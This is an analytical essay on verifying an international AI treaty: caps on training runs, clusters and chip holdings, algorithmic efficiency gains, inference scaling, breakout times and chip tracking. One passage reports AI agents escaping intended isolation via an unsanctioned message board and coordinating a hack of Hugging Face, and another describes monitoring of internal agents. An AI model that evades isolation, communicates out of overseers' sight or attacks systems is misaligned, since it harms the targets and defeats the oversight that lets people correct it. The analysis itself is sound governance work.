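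Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a bandwidth cap with a memory limit. It proposes dividing a data centre into groups just large enough to run today's biggest models. Training takes roughly six to ten times as much memory as serving, so a group would have only about a sixtieth of the memory needed to train a model ten times larger than the current frontier. A router would also send customers' requests to groups at random, making it hard for groups to cooperate on a model split between them. Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as much hardware or time. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis of an unbuilt design, and the company concedes that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than the frontier. As in MIRI's simulation, it matters that DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at each site.

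### Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges

Interconnect limits work because chips must constantly exchange data during pre-training. Reinforcement learning requires much less exchange, because most of the computation goes into letting the model attempt tasks, which separate groups of chips can do independently. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which the company Prime Intellect refined a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of more than 800 scattered machines. The machines making attempts did about four times as much computation as those updating the parameters. In this kind of training, attempts can come from a copy of the model several versions old, so new parameters can be sent while the work continues.

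To a traffic monitor, a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning look the same as serving customers. An interconnect limit would still slow the delivery of new parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 18 hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. But that delivery looks like loading a model for customers, so a loose exception for loading would let reinforcement learning through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing every model through a server that the inspectors trust, where they could confirm that it is approved. Some other training methods adjust only a small fraction of the parameters, so they send far less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and these methods for later work and say that the limits may not be effective against them.

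Interconnect limits would do more to prevent the training of new large models than the improvement of existing ones. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would therefore have to rely on approvals and on counting the computation used.

### Which definitions of a cluster survive

Defining a cluster by location alone no longer works, because Google's four regions would count as four clusters although they trained one model. A bandwidth test still identifies the networks used in ordinary training, but Google's links ran at a fifth or less of MIRI's 25 Gbps threshold, so it would miss them. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because it would soon cover ordinary internet connections, and Rahman rejects caps on those as unworkable and politically unacceptable.

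Defining a cluster as chips that work together, even at different sites, is legally sound because it covers any method developers invent. BIS's 2026 rule on rented chips takes this approach, as does part of the MIRI definition. It is harder to enforce, because an inspector has to show that the sites are working together. A limit on speed and memory at each site is easier to apply, since an inspector can check it by counting the chips in one place. This is the best of the site-by-site definitions, although it makes distributed training more expensive without preventing it.

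The added expense of training over many sites depends on the cap on cluster size. If the cap is below 16 H100-equivalents, a developer needs many tiny sites and suffers the largest efficiency losses. Under Miotti and colleagues' limit of about 10,100 H100s, each site could hold a large model. One such site does about 3.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak. Eight of them would do the equivalent of about 1.8×10^26 FLOP, after the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI calculates for eight sites. That is about five times as much as one site does, and each site would still obey the limit.

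Distributed training makes a cap on chip holdings more effective, because it wastes computation and so needs more chips for the same result. The experiments also support Al Ramiah and colleagues' advice to pair networking limits with a measure that tracks total computation.

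## How improving algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even a treaty that counted every operation at every site would become less effective over time, because developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models that took about the same computation to train, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on a broad exam of general knowledge. A cap chosen in 2020 to hold developers at GPT-3's level would not have stopped OpenAI from training gpt-oss-20b.

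Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation developers need to reach a given level of capability. If it improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 3×10^25 FLOP of training this year will take 10^25 next year. The gains come from better model designs, training methods and data. Epoch AI suspects that most come from data, which would make "algorithmic" a misnomer. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a powerful technique. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation.

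### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. It fits them to a scaling law in which each parameter and each piece of training data counts for more every year. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore rose about threefold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5 times. The estimate covers only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study.

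Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure. They merged the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by using more computation, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The estimate of Δb, the yearly rise in b, uses the most capable models. The yearly gain is e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times.

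That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from just twelve models. The estimated gain is 4x a year for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1, and the confidence intervals for the three generations run from 1x to 50x. Other methods give central estimates between 2.7x and 10x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a different quantity, how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. For each of 13 levels on a published index of ten benchmarks, MIRI found the models from 2023 to 2025 that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computation, and fitted a line through them. The median gain in efficiency was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60 times.

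The trend lines often rest on a handful of models. One implies a gain of almost 30,000 times a year, and another implies a gain of two times. MIRI's best guess is 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable and argued that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Newer models also do more of their computation while answering, which the training figures leave out. Yet the critic thought that three times a year was too low for catching up. The critic forecast that the computation needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 13-fold in one year, fairly close to MIRI's forecast of a 20-fold fall.

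Epoch AI's review of these estimates gives a figure of about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) reports that sources still disagreed by a factor of ten.

The gain from better algorithms also depends on the skill. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to older models also described newer ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising. A cap on training runs might therefore weaken quickly for mathematics and slowly for some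 other skills, although scores cannot rise much on a test where good models are already near the top.

### What a cap allows after a few years

If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP allows what C × g^t FLOP allowed at the start. The table shows this for the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The fourth column divides 10^24 by g^2 to give the cap that would be as strict after two years as 10^24 FLOP was at the start.

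| Yearly gain | Gain after two years | What a 10^24 cap then allows, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Cap needed to stay as strict (FLOP) | Time until the cap is ten times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9×10^24 | 1.1×10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 | 36 | 3.6×10^25 | 2.8×10^22 | 15 months |
| 16 | 256 | 2.6×10^26 | 3.9×10^21 | 10 months |
| 60 | 3,600 | 3.6×10^27 | 2.8×10^20 | 7 months |

The rates of 16 and 60 probably exaggerate how far developers could go under a treaty. Catching up is fast partly because developers can train on the outputs of stronger models and know that the target is reachable. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with fewer resources but doesn't give them access to a higher one. If a treaty banned large runs, developers would have no new, stronger models to distill from. A low cap would then weaken quickly until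 the permitted models matched the best ones from before the treaty, and more slowly after that. If the best earlier models took 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, catching up would take 14 to 20 months at MIRI's rates.

AI capabilities would keep improving under a fixed limit on computation. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year to their capability score, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Frontier models, which have also used more computation over time, have gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (0.56 points). A gain of that size would therefore take about two years under a fixed limit instead of one.

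### How the three caps compare

A FLOP cap on training runs weakens at the rate g. A cluster cap does too, because a cluster of fixed speed can train a better model each year in the same number of days. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then after two years a 100-day run at Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would match a run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP with the original algorithms, which is more than their separate run cap was meant to allow.

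Better algorithms also weaken the exemption for small clusters. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored could train a model in about 20 days that would have taken them two years at the start. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. After about eight years of threefold annual gains, or five years of sixfold gains, one H100 running at 40% of its peak could train in a year a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if the trend lasted that long.

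A cap on chip holdings, measured in H100-equivalents, becomes less effective at limiting training at the same rate as a cap on individual runs. It also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once, but this limit weakens as developers learn to run models with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites an estimate that the efficiency of running open models improves about threefold a year, after accounting for cheaper hardware.

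If a holdings cap counts chips instead of capacity, better hardware weakens it further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades. If the price of a chip stayed the same, a state that kept replacing its chips would have 2.25 times as much capacity after two years with the same number of chips. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would make the cap 81 times weaker after two years, compared with 36 times for a cap on capacity. This is another reason to count in H100-equivalents or TPP.

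### Whether the largest developers keep their lead

Efficiency gains also help the developers who already have the most chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who study the governance of computing power, argue that the largest developers will therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones become cheap. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller rival with 10^24. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same runs are equivalent to 3.6×10^27 and 3.6×10^25 FLOP at the old efficiency. The rival can do some things that only the leader could do before, but the leader is still a hundred times ahead, so it has time to find out what a new capability can do and to prepare defences before others have it.

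A uniform run cap removes most of this lead. The leader and the rival may each use 10^24 FLOP, and many other firms could afford to do the same. The leader would still have better methods, more experiments and more chips to run its finished models. Anyone who secretly trained with 10^25 FLOP would be using ten times as much compute as any law-abiding developer, and the resulting capabilities would be new to everyone. Under a cap, the argument therefore gives more reason to worry about cheating than to feel reassured.

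National caps on chip holdings could preserve a lead, since a state allowed ten times as many chips as another would keep ten times the capacity however much algorithms improved. That would suit the leading states and might be safer, but the other states would have to accept staying behind. Without a cap, the lead could widen, because some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

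### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms too

The formula assumes that g stays the same after the cap takes effect, but some evidence suggests that it would fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTMs they replaced. In Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a combined gain of more than 20,000 times from the transformer and later improvements. If many gains grow with scale, part of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from making runs bigger, and a cap would end that part.

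The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Other work supports the same conclusion, however. The Epoch AI guest article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training computation grows to match them, so capabilities eventually stop improving if computation stops growing.

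The same paper gives a reason for doubt, which is that researchers who could no longer scale up might concentrate on methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Developers have had little reason to look for such methods while they could buy more chips, so past research may be a poor guide to how many exist. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities kept improving over a recent year without much growth in training computation, though it thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

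A cap on each training run would slow research by preventing developers from testing ideas above the limit, but it would still allow thousands of small experiments at once. A cap on chip holdings set well below current stocks would slow research by making experiments compete with customers for the same chips. The run cap would slow research more if large-scale tests matter more than the number of experiments, and otherwise the holdings cap would.

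Automated research could raise g instead. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems do a growing share of AI research while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay constant. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He counts only the computation that runs the automated researchers and assumes that training and experiments never hold them back, whereas a run cap would try to make training hold them back. His result is therefore better evidence about uncapped research than about research under a treaty. It still shows why a run cap alone may be fragile, because such a cap leaves states free to run as many automated researchers as their chips allow.

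### Lowering the cap over time

The simplest remedy is to write reductions into the treaty, dividing the cap each year by the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. Businesses and governments would know the limits years ahead, and no later vote could block the reductions. However, the drafters would have to choose a rate. If they assumed a 3-fold gain each year and the actual gain was 16-fold, the cap would be 28 times too loose after two years. If they assumed 16-fold and the actual gain was 3-fold, it would be 28 times too strict.

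A smooth schedule may not fit the pattern of progress either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measures at 2023 levels of computation (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from LSTMs to transformers, and describes long periods of small refinements around such leaps. A schedule based on the average would be too strict in most years and too loose after a leap.

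Lowering the ban on training runs would eventually require lowering the treaty's other thresholds too. To offset a sixfold yearly gain, the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about two and a half years. Runs below 10^22 FLOP currently need no approval, so the drafters would have to lower that threshold and the 16-chip exemption as well. The rules would then cover more ordinary hardware owners, and inspectors would have to look for facilities that, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, become too small to find.

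States could let a technical body reset the thresholds as evidence arrives, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, instead of fixing a schedule. The body would learn from developers' applications for approval how much computation they use, which researchers today mostly have to guess. It could also give each finished model the same tests and calculate g directly, at least for declared runs, but it could not measure methods that a state kept secret.

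Whoever adjusts the cap would also have to act on noisy data. In tests on artificial data under realistic conditions, the method of Ho and colleagues (2025) took two to three months to detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. If algorithms improve 16-fold a year, a fixed cap allows twice as much effective compute after three months, so it would weaken considerably while regulators waited for firm evidence.

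The political objection is probably more serious. Each reduction would take permitted work away from somebody, and the state whose companies were best at small runs would have the most reason to refuse. A workable compromise would schedule modest automatic reductions that the body could speed up, slow down or cancel. The cap would then keep falling even if the body deadlocked.

Lowering a cap does not remove the models that developers already trained under the higher one. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, other states may never be able to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy. Regulators therefore have to lower the cap before anyone develops a dangerous model, when the evidence for lowering it is weakest.

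### Restricting the research itself

MIRI also proposes slowing algorithmic progress (g). Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Barnett counts work on better distributed training methods as research that makes verification harder. He thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

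Such restrictions could help even if they were imperfect. If they cut algorithmic gains from sixfold a year to twofold, the cap would be four times weaker after two years instead of 36 times, and the treaty body would have far longer to notice each change. Barnett adds that relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. Inspectors could track these researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers.

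Research is much harder to police than training, though. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP each, which one H100 can do in under an hour. No limit on computing power would catch work that small, so the ban would depend on what people say about their work. Researchers could also move to states that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them away from its classified research too, and a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove it.

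It would also be difficult to decide which research to restrict. A method that makes training cheaper may make permitted products cheaper too, and better data can improve a medical model as well as a general one. Barnett wants restrictions to cover only research that raises general capabilities, but leaves their exact scope open. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions they propose to expand over time, which gives scientists a reason to oppose even a narrow first version.

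AI systems that can do research are the greatest threat to restrictions on algorithmic research. Interviews with people would reveal little if the new ideas came from models running in a data centre. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models are used for, which a run cap was supposed to make unnecessary. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could recover from some other failures, such as tampering with chip monitors. Once a better method is public, every later run can use it, so the cap will already be weaker if the restrictions begin late.

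## What chips can still do under a limit on training runs

A cap on training alone stops applying once the model is finished. The owner can then run as many copies as the available chips allow, and let each copy work on a task for as long as seems worthwhile. Of the four run caps compared earlier, only Aguirre's also covers inference. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP nor the rescinded American threshold of 10^26 imposed any duty on inference.

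A cap on chip holdings would limit every use of the chips, including inference. It would also lengthen breakout time, which a cap on training runs would not do because it leaves the existing stock of chips in place.

### Spending more computation on each answer

A model often does better by working through a problem in many steps, or by making many attempts and keeping the best, than by answering at once. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure called the network thousands of times per move to look ahead. Without the search, the trained network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With the search, the same network reached 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

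These figures come from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, who argues that this effect could break any system of rules based on training thresholds. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then spends 10,000 times the usual computation on each task. Under the rule, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training run would comply with the strictest cap in the literature, but it would perform about as well as a model trained with the amount of computation at which the loosest caps begin.

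The 0.7 figure is uncertain. Ord takes it from research that estimates a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the answer in the example could be from 10^26 to 10^28. The two studies he cites date from 2021 and 2023, before the current reasoning models, and one of them used board games.

The rule also fails beyond a certain point, because with many techniques more computation stops helping. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. But developers have quickly raised the amount of computation that models can use well, and OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest for work whose results a computer can check, such as programming and some mathematics, and for tasks that take people a long time. Scher and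 colleagues count a future method that made much better use of inference among the major risks to their own treaty, partly because it might arrive with little warning.

One remedy is to count inference too, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for any measure of a model's performance. Ord objects that a training threshold separates possibly dangerous models from harmless ones before anybody uses them. If the threshold included inference, the same model would be legal for one task and illegal for another, and regulators would have to watch how people used it. He suggests a second, lower training threshold for models that have had the post-training needed to benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes that this would make the dividing line less clear.

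Developers can also use inference to produce training data. AlphaGo Zero's developers used search to find better moves, trained the network to predict those moves directly, and repeated the process about 1,960 times by Ord's estimate. A language-model developer could try something similar by having an existing model use a lot of computation on hard problems, then training a new model on the best answers. A cap on training runs would catch this only if it counted the computation that produced the answers, as Aguirre's does. Under a cap that counted only the final run, a state with many chips could do most of the work of improving a model and call it inference. As with reinforcement learning, the chips would not need fast links. Ord cautions that nobody knows whether repeated rounds would improve language models as much as they improved a Go program.

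### How many copies a chip can run

A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token it produces, where a token is a word or part of a word. The forum post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte each, running on 20 H100s. Together the chips read 60 terabytes per second, so reading all 1.6 terabytes of parameters takes about 27 milliseconds, and one user would get about 37 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes under a tenth of a millisecond, so the chips would spend more than 99% of their time waiting for memory.

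Operators avoid this waste by handling many conversations in the same pass, since the chips need to read the parameters only once for all of them. But each conversation also needs its own working data, and the model already fills the 80 gigabytes of memory on each of the 20 chips. Suppose the operator uses 40 H100s instead. Half of their 3.2 terabytes of memory holds the model, and the other half holds the working data of 160 agents (copies of the model carrying out tasks), if each needs 10 gigabytes. Because 40 chips read twice as fast as 20, reading all 3.2 terabytes still takes 27 milliseconds, and every agent gets 37 tokens per second.

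That comes to four agents per H100, or 4 million on a million H100s. The post's timing is calculated and the 10 gigabytes is assumed, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Long inputs lower it because they take extra work. Agents that pause while a program runs raise it by freeing up capacity, as do newer model designs that use only part of their parameters for each token. The result agrees with an estimate Ord cites from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies.

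A fixed number of chips can run many copies of a model or give each copy more computation. If each task takes 100 times the usual computation, a million H100s can handle 40,000 tasks at once instead of 4 million. Ord expects this trade-off to soften the arrival of the first human-level models, because few copies would be available at first and each might cost more than a human worker. A state with many chips could run 4 million agents on routine work one week and a few thousand on a hard research problem the next, and a limit on training runs would not restrict either use.

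### Thirty thousand agents and twelve hundred

Companies already run many agents. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At four agents per H100, they would occupy 7,500 chips, worth perhaps $230 million at 2025 prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

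Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much work it takes to supervise agents at this scale. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If the rate of bad actions stayed the same, ten times as many agents would take ten times as many bad actions, and people would see an even smaller fraction of the agents' work. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm, so it is better evidence about the burden of supervision than about danger.

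The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, did involve harm. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but the agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It reports that some 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on the board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that by working together, the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

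The incident suggests that doubling the number of cooperating agents can more than double what they achieve. But the agents were also good at hacking, and 1,200 copies of a much weaker model might have achieved nothing. At four agents per H100, 1,200 agents need only 300 chips, less than half the number BIS now lets a Chinese company rent in one data centre without a licence. No plausible cap on a country's holdings would have prevented the attack, but a cap on training runs might have, if it had been low enough to stop OpenAI from training the model.

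The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 30,000 agents, which even a national cap of 10,000 H100s would permit. A holdings cap would do more to limit the much larger deployments a government could attempt, such as millions of agents looking for weaknesses in another country's networks, or a national automated research programme. No deployment of that size has occurred, so the argument that one would be dangerous is an extrapolation from deployments about a hundred times smaller.

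Many copies of a mediocre AI worker may also be worth less than one would expect from their number. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capability index. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Models do better where results are easy to check. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

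### Public models on unequal stocks of chips

Developers have published the parameters of many strong models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes these open-weight models as more competitive than ever. A state that joined a treaty capping training runs would keep every model it had already downloaded and could still run it at any scale.

Without a treaty, a state with few chips falls behind both in the models it can train and in the number of copies it can run. Under a low cap on training runs, it could train models as large as anyone else's and use the same public ones, so its remaining disadvantage would mostly be having fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's customs-based figures, about seven times as much AI computing capacity has gone to the United States as to China since 2022. With the same public model, the United States could run about seven times as many agents. If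 it instead spent seven times as much computation on each task, Ord's rule implies a benefit equal to about four times as much training computation. The gap between single sites is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Ord expects the shift towards inference to make open-weight models less important, because a user who downloads one must still pay for the computation to run it. That holds for a criminal group or a small firm, but a government with a million H100s has already paid for its chips, and open-weight models spare it the remaining expense of training.

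Publishing a model's weights also weakens the controls its developer built in. Ansari finds that further training by a user removes these controls, although a cloud provider can still impose its own from outside the model. A government that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre is not subject to a cloud provider's controls.

Because chips would still be useful under a limit on training runs, states that are behind would have a reason to buy more of them, which the limit permits. This resembles the cruiser race that followed the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships but not the number of cruisers. More chips in every country would also shorten breakout times.

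### Breakout time

Breakout time under a cap on training runs depends on the chips a state already holds. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, while 10,000 would take about 290 days.

| H100s held | Agents at once, at four per chip | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
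| 100,000 | 400,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If the chips run at 50% of peak, as Scher and colleagues assume, all the times in the table are a fifth shorter. Spreading the run over eight sites would lengthen it from three days to a little over four, given the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI calculates.

A real breakout would take longer than the table shows, because the state would have to clear other work off the chips, connect them for training, and then refine and test the model. Its engineers might also never have managed a run of that size, because the treaty would have forbidden it. Nobody has measured how much time this adds. It could well be months for a state whose largest legal run was 10^24 FLOP, and much less for one whose companies had trained above the cap just before it took effect.

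The time a forbidden run would take is falling. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued under a run cap, the largest site could finish the same forbidden run about ten times faster after two years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the run would be a further nine times faster.

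Finke's four-month notice period for leaving a treaty accounts for the time needed to build a new data centre. If the chips were already installed, a state could announce its withdrawal and complete a 10^26 FLOP run long before the notice expired. To make such a run take four months, a cap on holdings would have to be about 24,000 H100s. The American share of the chips shipped since 2022 is over 10 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures, so the United States would have to give up more than 99% of its stock. Even then, two years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency would cut the four months to about two weeks.

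Scher and colleagues, who would leave existing chips in place, are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the treaty, would stop a state that tried to break out. Inspectors in the data centre would probably notice a switch to forbidden training at once, but three days is very little time for governments to agree on a response. The deterrent would have to be in place beforehand, such as automatic sanctions or equipment that limits the links between chips and takes weeks to replace. A cap on chip holdings would give governments more time, so they would not have to decide quickly, but no large AI power is likely to accept one.

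### Controlling training before it produces a dangerous model

The main reply to the worry about inference is that dangerous models must first be trained. If no model can cause a catastrophe, running a million copies of one is mostly ordinary commerce. Scher and colleagues therefore want AI development to stop before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm when run. After that point, they write, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls on inference would be more invasive. They say the same of AI that can substantially automate AI research, since it could find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

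This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for relying on a run cap in late 2026, because the condition about AI research may already be partly met. Anthropic says, based on its own records, that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of later models. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimated in its November assessment that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

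Controls on inference would be harder to apply than controls on training. Ansari rated 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use models, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state running models itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Checking queries also intrudes on users in a way that checking a training run does not, because queries contain people's medical questions, business plans and private messages.

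A holdings cap can be enforced without reading anyone's queries. But it limits total inference, whatever the purpose, so it would take chips from hospitals and software firms as readily as from a cyberweapons programme (the civilian loss is discussed later, under costs). By contrast, if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, IFP would encourage companies to move computing power from that research to inference and new applications, which it regards as the beneficial use. A run cap fits that policy much better than a holdings cap.

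However, IFP's distinction is hard to apply to chips, because Anthropic's 30,000 research agents run finished models, just as a customer-service system does. A government that wanted to restrict automated research but not customer service would have to find out what the agents were working on, which would again require intrusive monitoring.

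## Finding and counting a state's chips

Under a holdings cap, inspectors would need to know only how many chips a state has, not what the chips are doing. They would need a baseline count when the treaty starts, a record of every chip the state gains or scraps afterwards, and good reason to believe that it has hidden none. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already track new chips from the factory, but that finding hidden ones becomes infeasible as inspectors have to look for smaller sites.

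Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and distributed training lets several small ones do the work of a large one, whereas advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Inspectors would use declarations and site visits to locate the chips at one point in time, then monitor them with cameras or devices attached to the chips.

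### Who owns the existing chips

Outside researchers estimate the world's stock of chips from sales. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, estimates how much came from each chip model, and divides by estimated prices. Its total for all the main chip makers was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Capacity has grown about 2.6-fold in a year, so the total at the end of 2026 is probably around 50 million.

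Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the 2025 stock of AI chips among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A treaty body could therefore get most of the American baseline from these companies' inventories.

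Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

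Smuggling makes the ownership figures less reliable. *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, but its world total comes from sales, so it presumably still includes those chips, counted under other owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Adding the median to the 1.12 million gives China about 9% of the world's stock. That is consistent with Epoch AI's separate customs-based estimate of about 10%, although the latter covers a longer period.

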